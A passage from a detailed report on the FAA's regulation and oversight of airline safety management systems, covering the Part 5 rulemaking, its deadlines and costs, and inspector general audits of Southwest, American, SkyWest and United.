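Inspectors must also be willing to act when they recognise a weak system. The pilot project made the FAA a partner of the airlines it regulated, and Southwest Airlines had already shown how a partnership could go wrong. Southwest had missed inspections required by an airworthiness directive, an FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The airline reported the lapse to the FAA under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program but kept flying aircraft overdue for inspection.

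The affair became public in 2008, a year after the pilot project began. Southwest had flown thousands of flights in violation of FAA directives, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FAA inspectors cozy up to airlines* (2008). That April, the inspector general told Congress that the FAA's joint programmes with the industry depended on "the integrity of the people using them". He concluded that the agency had become too close to Southwest and that oversight had broken down as a result, according to Nextgov's *FAA moves to improve safety oversight* (2008). The DOT Office of Inspector General's summary of his testimony, *Actions Needed to Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008), attributes the event to breakdowns in three areas of FAA oversight and warns that other offices might have the same weaknesses.

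Some inspectors had objected to the FAA's oversight of airlines. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008) examined, among other things, how thoroughly the FAA had investigated whistleblowers' complaints about its oversight of Southwest. The inspectors' union, the Professional Aviation Safety Specialists (PASS), told a Senate committee that FAA employees had needed to seek help outside the agency to get their concerns addressed. PASS also complained that the FAA was too close to airlines and that the partnership programmes were being misused. As a union, it had an interest in arguing that inspectors needed more support, but the inspector general had reached a similar view of the relationship.

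The Secretary of Transportation chartered an independent review team the same year. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the team met with airlines, manufacturers, unions and others over 120 days and made 13 recommendations on airworthiness directives, voluntary disclosure, the FAA's culture, the role of inspectors and SMS. By September, the FAA's acting administrator was reporting progress on closing the gaps in oversight.

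The House of Representatives proposed stronger measures in a bill to reauthorise the FAA. FlightGlobal reported that the bill called for more safety inspectors, an independent office to investigate whistleblowers' complaints, and a two-year cooling-off period for inspectors who left the agency. It would also have required the FAA to move supervisory inspectors between airline oversight offices every five years and review its oversight database monthly for compliance trends.

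The Southwest affair bears on SMS because both voluntary disclosure and SMS rely on the airline to find its own failures and on the inspector to check that the remedy is real. Under voluntary disclosure, the FAA also forgoes a civil penalty for a promptly disclosed violation, within some limits. The check needed at Southwest was simple, because an aircraft is either overdue for an inspection or it isn't, and an inspector needs no special training in risk to see that an overdue one should not fly. The failure therefore had more to do with the relationship between the agency and the airline than with inspectors' lack of skill.

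Leniency would be harder to detect under an SMS, because so much depends on the inspector's judgement. An inspector who has spent three years helping an airline build its system also has a personal stake in that system looking sound. But an SMS produces written records of hazards, ratings and controls, which give a second reviewer more to examine than a conversation between an airline and its inspector would.

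A supervisor who had followed an airline through the pilot project, from its gap analysis to level three, would have learned things about it that no course could teach, and the proposed rotation would have moved that person elsewhere. But that familiarity also makes it harder to tell an airline that its system is weak. Having a separate office read the same records could reduce this problem without losing the supervisor's knowledge, though it would take more staff.

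GAO's 2014 interviews could not show whether the pilot project had made inspectors more lenient, because a company has little reason to complain to an auditor that its inspector is too easy on it. The 20 organisations worried that inspectors might be inconsistent or poorly trained, and four feared that the FAA would use hazard data from an SMS against them. A better test would have been to have inspectors from another office re-examine some of the systems that the FAA had validated. GAO did not do this in either audit, and the FAA did not mention any such check when it issued the rule.

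## From pilot project to Part 5, 2010 to 2018

The FAA took its first formal step toward an SMS rule on 12 February 2009, when it chartered a rulemaking committee of members from airlines, maintenance companies, manufacturers and their trade associations to advise on what the rule should cover. That night, Colgan Air flight 3407, a regional turboprop, crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The accident led Congress to require an SMS rule, but the FAA had begun preparing one before the crash.

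The FAA's July 2009 advance notice drew 89 comments, only 13 of them from Part 121 airlines or associations representing them or their employees. Charter operators, repair stations and manufacturers also had an interest, because the notice raised the possibility of a rule for them too. According to the Federal Register, most commenters wanted the FAA to follow ICAO's framework and let each company choose its own methods and build on programmes it already had.

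The committee gave similar advice on 31 March 2010 and proposed an order for extending the requirement. Airlines would come first, because they carried the most people and had the most experience with SMS. Charter operators and the repair stations serving both groups would follow, and manufacturers would come last. The committee also worried about small companies and suggested that the FAA consider alternatives, such as continuing the voluntary programme for operators that flew internationally.

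In response to the Colgan crash, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which became law on 1 August 2010. The Act ordered the FAA to require an SMS at every Part 121 airline and gave the agency 90 days to propose a rule and 24 months to finish it.

The Act also told the FAA to consider including four voluntary programmes in the requirement, but the FAA left them all voluntary. Two were ASAP and FOQA. Another was the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit and record how crews handle threats and errors. The FAA considered these audits too complex and costly for some airlines. The fourth was the Advanced Qualification Program, which lets an airline design its own crew training around data on how crews perform. The FAA thought this custom training worked best for companies with stable staff and routes.

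### The proposal and the missed deadline

The FAA published its proposal on 5 November 2010, within a week of the 90-day limit. It extended the comment period to 7 March 2011 and received 69 comments. It also withdrew the 2009 advance notice because Congress had now required a rule.

The final rule took much longer. GAO found that the Office of the Secretary of Transportation did not begin its review until 12 April 2012, less than four months before the statutory deadline of 30 July. The office returned the draft to the FAA in March 2013, and the FAA resubmitted it that June. The draft reached the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews significant regulations for the White House, in May 2014. The FAA attributed the delay to the length of the department's review and the complexity of the cost-benefit analysis. GAO did not evaluate the review process or the analysis, so it is unclear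 how much each contributed.

The FAA published the rule on 8 January 2015, more than 29 months late. If it had met the deadline and allowed the same time for compliance, airlines would have needed a complete SMS by about the end of September 2015 instead of March 2018. The delay frustrated some airlines that wanted to know the final requirements, but it also gave participants in the pilot project another two and a half years to work on their systems.

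### Where the requirements came from

The structure of Part 5 came from ICAO. The FAA's committee and several commenters wanted a close match so that foreign authorities would accept an American airline's SMS. Commenters disagreed about whether the proposed rule was performance-based, setting results for airlines to achieve, or process-based, telling them what steps to take. The FAA answered that the rule specified a basic set of processes but not the methods for carrying them out. It warned that a purely performance-based rule would depart from ICAO's requirements and could make it harder for US airlines to operate in countries that enforced them.

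The FAA did not adopt the part of ICAO's standard that required airlines to analyse recorded flight data from aircraft weighing more than 27,000 kilograms. It had left FOQA voluntary partly because of its cost, so it planned to file a difference with ICAO.

The FAA made several changes in response to comments on the proposal, including the narrower definition of a hazard. Manufacturers asked whether "continuous" monitoring meant watching a system 24 hours a day, and the FAA removed the word. Two trade groups wanted the FAA to put the SMS requirements in the existing airline regulations, where it could tailor them to airlines. The FAA kept them in a separate Part 5 so that it could later apply the same standard to other companies, as it did in 2024.

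The pilot project influenced the rules about managers more directly. The FAA considered the personal involvement of managers at every level essential to an SMS, but found during the project that not everyone understood this. It therefore proposed that each airline define the safety responsibilities of all its employees, from line staff to executives.

The project also helped the FAA explain how the rule would work at airlines of different sizes. The Small Business Administration wanted the FAA to limit the requirement to managing incidents, reporting them to the FAA and making strategic decisions. It argued that an SMS mainly helps departments share information, and that small airlines may have no trouble doing that. The FAA refused because those measures covered only part of safety assurance. Instead, it added a provision that an SMS must suit the size, scope and complexity of the airline's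 operation.

The FAA illustrated this with approaches based on those of airlines in the project. A large airline might have full-time auditors and its own software, while a very small one could track hazards in a spreadsheet and have line employees carry out audits alongside their usual work. A small airline might also form a committee only when it had a decision to make.

The FAA's own estimates suggest that the work might not scale down well to small airlines. The agency expected an airline with nine or fewer aircraft to spend 3,045 hours a year on its implementation plan and SMS documents during the first three years, compared with 2,732 hours for a medium-sized airline. It noted that medium and large airlines already had quality management systems, which would reduce their costs. Still, 3,045 hours is the work of about one and a half full-time employees, which is a lot for a company with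 a handful of aircraft.

The rule did not require an airline's contractors to have an SMS, even though one of the two accidents the FAA described at length in its proposal involved contract maintenance. Air Midwest flight 5481 crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003, killing 21 people, after mechanics misadjusted the controls for the elevator, which pitches the nose up and down. One company supplied the mechanics and another the maintenance facility, which had no FAA repair station certificate. Part 5 instead required the airline to analyse the risk of such an arrangement before entering into it. Some commenters feared that airlines would impose the SMS requirements on their suppliers anyway, and the FAA replied that airlines could do so by contract but did not have to.

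### The calendar

Part 5 gave airlines three deadlines, all counted from the date the rule took effect.

| Date | What had to happen | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2015 | The FAA published the rule | 0 |
| 9 March 2015 | The rule took effect | 2 |
| 9 September 2015 | Each airline submitted an implementation plan | 8 |
| 9 March 2016 | The FAA approved the plan | 14 |
| 9 March 2018 | Each airline had a complete SMS | 38 |

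Several commenters wanted between nine and 18 months to submit a plan. The FAA kept the six months it had proposed but added a separate deadline for approval, making the whole process a year, based on the average time airlines in the pilot project had taken. An airline that started from nothing on the day of publication would have had eight months to write its plan, and FAA inspectors would have had six to review it.

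This average probably understates how long the work took, because it covers only the 17 plans that the FAA had validated by January 2012 and leaves out airlines that were taking longer. The project had 26 airlines in November 2010, so at least nine of them still had no validated plan 14 months later, unless some had left the project or merged. About a third of the early participants, then, apparently took longer than the rule would allow.

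These airlines were volunteers with no deadline, so some may have been in no hurry. The year was also more comfortable than the average suggests, because by 2015 nearly every airline had at least started a plan. An airline with a validated plan could submit a shorter document covering only what it needed to change.

The evidence for the three-year period was weaker. The FAA relied on participants' plans, which typically had three-year schedules, but airlines had set these schedules themselves and faced no penalty for missing them. The FAA did not report how long any airline had taken. The FAA also cited the experience of other countries' regulators and the support of five commenters, including Southwest and the main pilots' union.

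It is also unclear whether the three years in those plans included the time spent writing them, as the three years under Part 5 did. An airline that received approval in March 2016 had only two years left to build its system, and three commenters had asked the FAA not to count the planning period for this reason. The FAA reasoned that small airlines would not need longer than the large and medium-sized airlines in the project because their systems would be simpler. That is reasonable, but small airlines also had fewer people to do the work.

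Pinnacle Airlines, whose 2004 crash had led the NTSB to recommend an SMS rule, objected to having the FAA approve the plans. It argued that airlines change constantly and would have to wait for permission each time they revised a plan. The FAA still required approval of the plans because it wanted some control over whether airlines would finish on time. For the SMS itself, it chose acceptance, which allows an airline to change its system first and have the FAA review the change afterwards. Changes in an airline's operation are a common source of hazards, so it would make little sense to make the airline wait before adjusting its SMS in response.

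In its January 2015 notice to staff, the FAA warned that a plan with every component due for evaluation in the last month would put unrealistic demands on the inspectors in the certificate management team. It told teams to be careful about approving revisions that moved all the completion dates to the end of the three years. A team that approved a revised plan also confirmed that it had enough people to evaluate the work on the new dates.

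### Why participants got no automatic credit

Delta and the main airline trade association, among others, asked the FAA to exempt participants in the pilot project from some of the new requirements, or at least to give them credit for their progress. The FAA refused. It had based both the project's guidance and the proposed rule on ICAO's framework, but an airline's system could still differ from what Part 5 required. It also refused credit for systems certified through outside programs, such as the International Air Transport Association's safety audit, because it had not reviewed them and they might lack some elements of an SMS.

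Even an airline that had finished the pilot project therefore had to compare its SMS with the rule and submit a plan for closing any gaps. To make this easier, the FAA attached a "bridging tool" to its notice. This table goes through the processes in the 2010 circular, the guidance participants had followed, and lists what Part 5 changed.

Many of the changes concerned who was responsible. The circular had given duties to "top management". Part 5 gave them to the accountable executive, who had to personally review the company's safety performance and order action if it was poor. The airline also had to specify which levels of management could decide that a risk was acceptable.

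Under the circular, an airline's safety policy encouraged employees to report hazards, but under Part 5 the policy had to set out requirements for reporting them. Part 5 also set how long an airline must keep its records, including training records for as long as the employee worked there and safety communications for 24 months.

The FAA noted no change in the steps for identifying hazards and controlling their risks, the part of an SMS that participants most often found hardest. The hypothetical airline with 40 jets would have had to rewrite parts of its safety policy and its record-keeping rules but could have kept its risk matrix and its procedure for towing aircraft.

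The refusal thus meant some extra paperwork for participants, but they lost little of their earlier work. It was also a sensible precaution, because FAA staff had helped airlines build the systems that the agency then validated, and automatic credit would have turned those validations into findings of legal compliance without further review. The tool was only advisory, and each certificate management team still had to judge the airline's SMS against the regulation. Its main shortcoming was that it came late, after airlines had worked from the circular for more than four years before the FAA told them exactly how the final rule differed.

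### Protecting safety data

An SMS produces written evidence of an airline's own weaknesses, and airlines worried about who might read it. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal agency records, including those that companies have given the agencies. The advisory committee wanted protection from such requests, from lawsuits and from FAA enforcement. Sixteen of the companies and associations that commented on the proposal warned that airlines might share less information with the FAA if the public could obtain it.

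The FAA first responded by collecting as little as possible. Under Part 5, an airline submits only its implementation plan and keeps its other SMS records available for inspectors. The airlines' trade association and the engine maker GE supported this approach but did not think it was enough.

Congress went further in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which became law on 14 February 2012. The act limited the FAA's power to release reports and data that a company had produced or collected to develop and run an SMS and had submitted voluntarily. The FAA explained in the final rule that this protection does not cover records required by other regulations, such as crew training records, does not bind other government bodies that receive the information, and does not necessarily keep documents out of a civil lawsuit. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, had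 opposed any protection beyond existing law because it could make evidence harder to obtain.

Suppose the hypothetical airline gives its inspector a set of reports about tugs nearly hitting parked aircraft. The FAA should refuse a journalist who asks for them. But if a tug later injures a passenger, the passenger's lawyer could ask a court to make the airline hand over the same reports, and the airline would have to persuade the court to protect them.

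The FAA also kept its discretion over enforcement and did not rule out using what it learned through an SMS to punish an airline. The committee got most of what it wanted on public requests, but not on lawsuits or enforcement.

### The cost-benefit analysis

In the 2010 proposal, the FAA estimated that the rule would cost $710.8 million over 20 years and bring benefits of $1,143.1 million. For the final rule, it estimated costs of $224.3 million over ten years and benefits of $205.0 million to $472.3 million. The benefits were the value of avoided deaths, injuries, aircraft damage, accident investigations and employee compensation claims.

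At the low end of the range, the rule costs more than it saves. The gap widens after discounting, which gives less weight to money that comes later. At the FAA's discount rate of 7 per cent a year, costs come to $135.1 million and benefits to between $104.9 million and $241.9 million, or between 78 cents and $1.79 for each dollar of cost. The FAA still concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

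The FAA did not estimate the cost of fixing the hazards that airlines find, even though the benefits depend on those fixes. If the hypothetical airline prevents an accident by having someone walk beside the wing of every aircraft under tow, the avoided accident counts as a benefit, but that person's wages do not count as a cost. The ten-year period biases the comparison against the rule, because it includes costs from 2014 but benefits only from 2017.

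The FAA based its estimate of the benefits on a count of past accidents that an SMS might have mitigated. It cut the count from 172 to 123, and in the preamble it linked the cut to the comments without saying which accidents it had dropped or why. Officials told GAO that these decisions were hard. If airlines had already reduced the chance of a similar accident in another way, the FAA could count only part of the benefit. It also had to divide the benefits of some accidents between the airline rule and a separate proposal for airports, to avoid counting them twice.

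An airport trade association examined 53 of the 89 accidents used to support the airport proposal and concluded that 37 had little or no connection with anything an airport's SMS might do. The association represented airports that would have to pay for the rule. Its figures do not apply to airlines, but they show how differently two groups could read the same accident reports.

The result also depends heavily on rare events. The FAA valued each life saved at $8.9 million. At that rate, the 49 deaths in the Comair crash at Lexington come to about $436 million, nearly twice the estimated cost of the rule over ten years. Preventing one large accident could therefore determine whether the rule pays for itself, and a review of past crashes cannot reliably predict whether the rule will prevent one.

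The voluntary period gave the FAA a reasonable idea of what an SMS cost to set up, but not of how many accidents it would prevent. For the costs, the FAA could use a survey of volunteer airlines that were already building an SMS. It estimated that three years of documentation, excluding labour, would cost $24,000 for a small airline, $95,000 for a medium-sized one and $337,500 for a large one.

The analysis contributed to the rule's delay, although it could affect only the details and not the decision to have a rule. When a trade association argued that small airlines had too few incidents for an SMS to be worthwhile, the FAA replied that Congress had required it. The details were still open, and the FAA considered giving airlines more time, for example, but concluded that the small saving would not make up for the delayed benefits.

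### How many airlines met the deadline

A published count of the airlines that had a complete SMS by 9 March 2018 is hard to find. The FAA should at least have been able to count the approved plans, because it told managers in a notice to record each approval in its tracking database. In the same notice, it told its offices to treat an airline without an acceptable plan by March 2016 like one that had broken any other regulation.

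A new airline that applied for a Part 121 certificate after the rule took effect had to show that it met all of Part 5 before it could start flying. The same requirement applied to earlier applicants that had not finished certification by March 2018.

Every Part 121 carrier therefore needed an SMS to operate legally after that date. But this does not show that each airline complied on time, and without a public count it is impossible to compare the airlines that joined the pilot project with the few that did not.

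## Oversight of airline safety management after the mandate

Once airlines had built their systems, FAA inspectors had to judge whether those systems worked. GAO had warned in 2014 that inspectors lacked the guidance and training to do so. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later audited FAA oversight at five airlines: Allegiant (2019), Southwest (2020), American (2021), SkyWest (2025) and United (2026).

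In 2015 the FAA also changed its approach to violations by introducing what it now calls the Compliance Program. An airline that breaks a rule without intent or recklessness, and is willing and able to fix the problem, agrees on a plan with its inspectors and usually avoids a penalty. The FAA took 572 enforcement actions against American Airlines between 2010 and 2015. Over the next five years it took 310, and opened 516 of the new, non-punitive compliance actions. The new approach made inspectors more dependent on the airline's own account of what had gone wrong and how much it mattered.

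### Southwest Airlines

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) followed a hotline complaint and the death of a passenger on flight 1380 in April 2018, when debris from a failed engine broke into the cabin. The auditors worked from July 2018 to December 2019 and looked closely at two problems the FAA already knew about.

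One problem was that Southwest was giving pilots wrong figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft, which affect how a plane handles, especially at take-off and landing. Ground staff counted bags by hand and a gate agent typed in the totals, and both made mistakes. In 2018 the airline agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights and investigate every discrepancy over 300 pounds. Between March 2018 and July 2019 there were more than 4,000 errors of at least that size. In each of those months, between 7 and 24 errors exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

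FAA regulations require accurate figures but do not define "accurate". Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not harm safety. The FAA used that figure as the threshold above which the airline had to report an error, though it did not adopt it as a definition. The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program requires an airline to stop the violation it reports, but the principal inspector accepted repeated reports of the same problem because Southwest had rated the risk as low and because the inspector wanted to limit the office's paperwork. The FAA closed its investigation without enforcement action, although the principal inspector did not think the airline had found the true cause.

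The other problem concerned 88 used aircraft, most of them from foreign airlines. Before a used aircraft like these carries passengers in the United States, someone must check its records and condition against US standards, which normally takes three to four weeks. Southwest hired private representatives whom the FAA had authorised to do this work. They relied on the airline's summaries of the records and approved 71 of the 88 aircraft, each on the day a repair station inspected it.

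FAA inspectors began finding undocumented repairs in 2017. Southwest reviewed its paperwork and found 360 major repairs it had not known about, but it found nothing in quick visual checks of 32 aircraft. The FAA let all 88 aircraft keep flying while Southwest carried out full inspections, which the agency and the airline had agreed would be finished by July 2020. By October 2019 Southwest had inspected 39 aircraft and found undocumented, unverifiable or substandard repairs on 24, which had made more than 150,000 flights. The clean visual checks had been poor evidence of low risk, and an inspector who knew how to test a risk assessment might have asked whether such checks could reveal the faults at all.

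The inspector general concluded that in both cases the FAA had let the airline substitute a risk assessment for compliance with a regulation. Part 5 forbids this, and the FAA had promised during the rulemaking that it would not happen.

The auditors also found that the FAA had no guidance on reviewing risk assessments and that inspectors did not consistently evaluate them. For example, inspectors approved major changes to Southwest's pilot training without asking for the risk assessment that Part 5 requires before such changes, which the airline had not done. In February 2019, a Southwest jet with 146 passengers struck the runway with both wings while trying to land in strong gusts at Windsor Locks, Connecticut. The FAA investigated and recommended that the airline consider including gusts in its wind limits, without knowing that Southwest's own assessment had found that the gusts, the wind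 shear and the pilots' loss of control were not hazards.

The FAA also had no guidance on judging safety culture, which it defines as the shared values and behaviour that put safety ahead of competing goals. The auditors interviewed 46 FAA oversight staff, and 28 had concerns about Southwest's culture. When the airline applied to fly to Hawaii, FAA managers said they could not take those concerns into account because Southwest met the technical requirements. A spokesperson told Fox News that the airline "adamantly" disagreed with the references to its safety culture and called them unsubstantiated. The concerns were opinions, but they came from people who dealt with the airline, and the FAA had given those people no method for turning their opinions into findings.

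The DOT Office of Inspector General made 11 recommendations, including guidance on evaluating risk assessments and safety culture, and a control to stop airlines and inspectors from using an SMS as a substitute for compliance. The FAA accepted all 11 and promised the guidance on safety culture by September 2020 and the guidance on risk assessments a year later. It had already replaced the managers of the Southwest office in June 2019, and it promised to ground any of the 88 aircraft that had not been fully inspected by the end of January 2020.

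The FAA partly defended its handling of weight and balance. In July 2018 it had asked the office that oversees Alaska Airlines to review the matter, and that office judged the approach appropriate and said Southwest's figures were improving. Errors did decline over the period. But without guidance on how to test a risk assessment, inspectors from another office were not much better able to question Southwest's.

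### American Airlines

For *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021), the DOT Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 60 maintenance compliance actions from the 516 that the FAA had opened at American in fiscal years 2016 to 2020. These covered 185 separate violations. The airline was supposed to find the root cause of each, meaning the underlying reason for the error, so that it could prevent a repeat.

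In 171 of the 185 cases, or 92 per cent, FAA inspectors accepted an explanation that the auditors considered inadequate. In 50 of these, the airline gave no cause or only repeated the findings. After the FAA found untagged aircraft parts on a paper recycling bin and on top of some lockers, American replied that the parts had been on the bin and that it could not determine why. In the other 121 cases, it blamed human error. American gave the "complacency of the Supervisor" as the root cause of one missed maintenance step, without asking why the supervisor had grown complacent or why nobody else caught the mistake.

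The 92 per cent figure needs some care because it includes 121 cases that the auditors judged by industry practice not yet in FAA guidance. The FAA did not tell inspectors until October 2020, after the sample period, that human error should not count as a root cause. The other 50 cases, 27 per cent of the sample, had no real explanation and fail by any standard.

Inspectors also rarely questioned American's risk ratings. The airline rated 141 of 193 findings as low or very low risk. In one of these, a mechanic had signed for tyre pressure checks without ever using a gauge. American rated the finding very low risk and listed the possible outcome as a failure to track its gauges properly. It did not consider that an aircraft might take off with the wrong tyre pressure.

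A rating also determines who at the airline must deal with a problem. One American Airlines aircraft flew for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. The airline classed this under "accident or incident", which led to a moderate rating and required a director to approve the remedy. If it had used the "airworthiness" category, the rating could have been serious, which would have required a vice president's approval. American's risk matrix had 14 categories, but the airline used only five.

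Three FAA inspections of the airline's SMS within about a year produced very different results.

| Inspection | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020, routine | One inspector | A problem on 1 of 21 questions |
| October to December 2020, ordered by headquarters | One inspector, six broad questions | No problems |
| October 2020 to March 2021, routine | Six inspectors | Problems on 19 of 21 questions, 27 findings in all |

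The team of six used the same checklist as the lone inspector in January. Most of the questions concerned whether managers had enough authority and whether processes existed, so the team worked around the wording to examine actual cases. It found risks in the wrong category, missing hazard records and unverified corrective actions. It also found that the local FAA office had earlier approved some of the cases the team criticised. The FAA credited both the larger team and the workaround, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

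Here FAA inspectors recognised that an SMS was weaker than its paperwork suggested. The FAA had described no such case in the voluntary years. The six inspectors came from the local office, so at least some of the FAA inspectors overseeing American could make that judgement when they had time and looked past the checklist. The office had never done a team inspection like this before.

The other inspectors had limited training. Inspectors described their SMS training as a high-level overview that did not cover how to review a risk rating. The auditors interviewed 18 maintenance inspectors. Five had no training in root cause analysis, and six of the other 13 thought theirs lacked the necessary detail. Some of the root cause analysis training was a two-hour computer course.

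The inspector general made seven recommendations. The FAA agreed to train inspectors to evaluate risk assessments, starting by the end of 2022. It accepted team inspections but proposed to use its existing national evaluation programme, in which outside inspectors examine an airline. The inspector general objected that these teams come only once every five years, whereas local offices review an SMS annually. The FAA also said it had no legal power to make an airline supply a written root cause analysis. The inspector general thought the FAA was interpreting its authority to obtain records too narrowly.

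### SkyWest, United and access to the records

The two most recent audits found difficulties at an earlier step. Before inspectors can evaluate a risk assessment, they need to see it.

The DOT Office of Inspector General reported in its summary of the SkyWest audit that the FAA had failed for more than four years to resolve problems with how the regional airline remotely approved aircraft to return to service after maintenance. *FAA has not resolved ongoing issues in SkyWest maintenance* (Aviation News Online, 2025) dates the audit to 28 July 2025. Slow access to SkyWest's data, turnover among FAA staff and managers, and poor communication contributed to the FAA's failure. FAA managers had told inspectors to handle violations by a method that was not in the agency's guidance, and inspectors did not always recognise repeated violations. The seven recommendations include a procedure for escalating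 long delays in obtaining an airline's data. The summary does not discuss how inspectors judged SkyWest's risk assessments.

The United audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025, after a series of engine failures and emergency landings. FAA inspectors told the auditors that United would not give inspectors remote access to its SMS records, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*. United would show them extracts in a virtual meeting, where they could take notes but not screenshots, or let them read records under supervision at a United facility without taking copies. Inspectors are entitled to request and review these records under certain conditions, but some did not know this.

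United is cautious because of the compromise over data in Part 5. Anything an inspector takes away becomes a federal record, which the law only partly protects from public requests. The arrangement limits the risk of disclosure, but it makes it hard for an inspector to compare this year's risk ratings with last year's or show a doubtful rating to a colleague.

Staff shortages weakened oversight further. A third of the positions in the FAA's United office were vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. Broderick reported in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* that two inspectors oversaw more than 2,000 engines and that one of them was due to retire in 2026. The office failed to complete 8 of 22 required inspections of United's most important repair contractors in fiscal year 2023 and 13 of 22 the next year. Managers told inspectors to carry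 out some inspections by video, although FAA policy was to postpone them.

The inspector general made six recommendations, including one to teach all inspectors how the law protects SMS data. The FAA agreed with most of them and promised to finish the work by the end of 2026. United told the Associated Press, in a statement published in The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*, that it worked with the FAA daily and had long supported more resources for the agency. The FAA's own periodic evaluation of the airline, prompted by the 2024 incidents, had found no significant safety problems.

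### Had the voluntary years prepared these inspectors?

Southwest, SkyWest and United were all in the pilot project, and United had reached level four by March 2014. The progress of Southwest and SkyWest is harder to establish. American probably took part, because nearly every carrier had joined by then, but neither the 2021 audit nor the one on Southwest mentions the project. Still, at least three of the offices that the inspector general criticised oversaw an airline that had done years of voluntary safety management work.

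The strongest evidence that the project failed to teach inspectors judgement comes from senior FAA managers. They told the auditors that the FAA office overseeing Southwest was not ready to oversee an SMS when it accepted the airline's, because the agency had rushed the process and the training to meet the rule's deadlines. By then, the FAA had been running voluntary programmes for about a decade, and Southwest had taken part. If the project had given that office practice in judging an SMS, the office should have had less left to do before the deadlines.

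The lack of written guidance supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the FAA still had no guide to reviewing risk matrices, although inspectors and airlines had been working with them since 2007. It could have used examples from the project to show inspectors how to tell good matrices from bad ones.

Another explanation is that inspectors learned a good deal but the FAA did not retain that knowledge. The turnover at SkyWest and the vacancies at United fit this explanation, since an inspector who helped United reach level four in 2014 could easily have left by 2024. But staff losses do not explain the lack of a guide, and the audits of Southwest and American do not attribute the weak reviews to vacancies. They describe offices of experienced people who had neither a method nor a mandate to challenge an airline's rating.

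Some inspectors clearly had the judgement needed, including the team at American. The FAA's SMS Program Office had also warned that Southwest might have a process that let it bypass required risk assessments, and most of the staff interviewed about Southwest's oversight distrusted the airline's culture. The main difficulty at Southwest was that FAA managers accepted the airline's rating despite these concerns, much as they had in the 2008 affair over missed inspections.

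These airlines may also have been unusual, since the inspector general did not choose them at random. A complaint and a death led to the Southwest audit, members of Congress had named Allegiant and American, and United had suffered several incidents. The auditors planned an industry-wide review but narrowed it to individual airlines, so the audits cannot show how many of the other offices had similar problems.

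But the lack of guidance and the thin training were national problems, so they affected inspectors at well-run airlines too. The root cause findings at American also matched those at Southwest and Allegiant, according to Aviation Week's *Inspector General Audit Finds FAA Inspection Shortcomings*. These gaps might do little harm at a well-run airline, because its own risk assessments would usually be sound. They matter most at a badly run airline, where the inspector is supposed to be the safeguard.

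Some of the weakness in FAA oversight existed before the mandate. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010) found that FAA oversight of the airline was not rigorous enough to detect the maintenance problems that complainants had reported. The voluntary programme had to improve oversight that was already weak on ordinary maintenance rules, so it would be unfair to blame the programme for all the problems that later audits found.

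On balance, the audits suggest that inspectors learned the vocabulary of SMS from the voluntary years and a minority gained real skill, but that the FAA still lacked a reliable way to judge an airline's risk decisions.

### What inspectors must do now

The FAA currently instructs its inspectors through its main handbook, Order 8900.1, and the checklists in its Safety Assurance System, the software they use to plan and record their work. Under the handbook, an inspector who finds a violation should work with the airline to establish the root cause and agree on a remedy. Since October 2020, "the mechanic made a mistake" has not been an adequate root cause, and the inspector should ask what led to the mistake.

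The local office uses the checklist of 21 questions each year to review the SMS as a whole. The FAA declined to rewrite the checklist after the American audit. Instead, it committed to telling inspectors by September 2022 that the questions do not limit what they may examine, which would make the workaround at American approved practice. It also planned to add SMS questions to its national evaluations by March 2022, and to publish a policy by the end of 2022 on how inspectors should request and analyse the results of an airline's risk assessments.

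Suppose the hypothetical airline with 40 jets has rated the risk of tugs hitting parked aircraft as low. An inspector following these instructions would confirm that the airline has a process for rating risks and also ask for the evidence behind this rating. If a tug had hit a wing, the inspector would not accept "the driver was careless" as the cause and would ask why the person walking beside the wing had not stopped the tug. The inspector would also check that the airline had carried out its fix before closing the case.

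It is unclear how fully the FAA has put all this into practice. According to Broderick, the inspector general found in 2026 that the agency had dealt with most of the issues in the earlier audits but that inspectors still struggled to use SMS data. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported that the FAA had not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 on reviewing airlines' SMS and data. So eight years after the compliance deadline, and almost two decades after the pilot project began, the FAA was still working on advice that GAO had wanted ready in January 2015.

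### Has the rule made flying safer?

The FAA told the inspector general in 2021 that its risk-based approach had "sustained an exemplary safety record". The record is exemplary, but it was already so before the rule. The death on Southwest flight 1380 was the first passenger death in a US airline accident in more than nine years. That run without a passenger death began soon after the Colgan crash of February 2009, when few airlines had joined the pilot project, and ended about five weeks after the deadline for a complete SMS. Neither the run nor its end is strong evidence about the rule's effect.

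Fatal accidents are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose US airlines would average one fatal passenger accident every five years without the rule, and the rule halved that rate. The expected number over ten years would be two without the rule and one with it. But there would be about a 40 per cent chance of seeing one accident or none even if the rule had no effect, and about a 25 per cent chance of seeing two or more even if it did halve the rate.

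Less serious accidents are more common and offer a better test. The FAA had counted about 12 accidents a year that an SMS might have mitigated. If SMS prevented a fifth of them, there would be about 30 in three years instead of 37. The three-year total would typically vary by about six through chance, so the improvement would barely show. It might show over ten years, but by then airlines would also have newer aircraft and better warning systems, and the rule took effect in the same year as the Compliance Program. Separating the effects of these changes using one set of national figures would be close to impossible.

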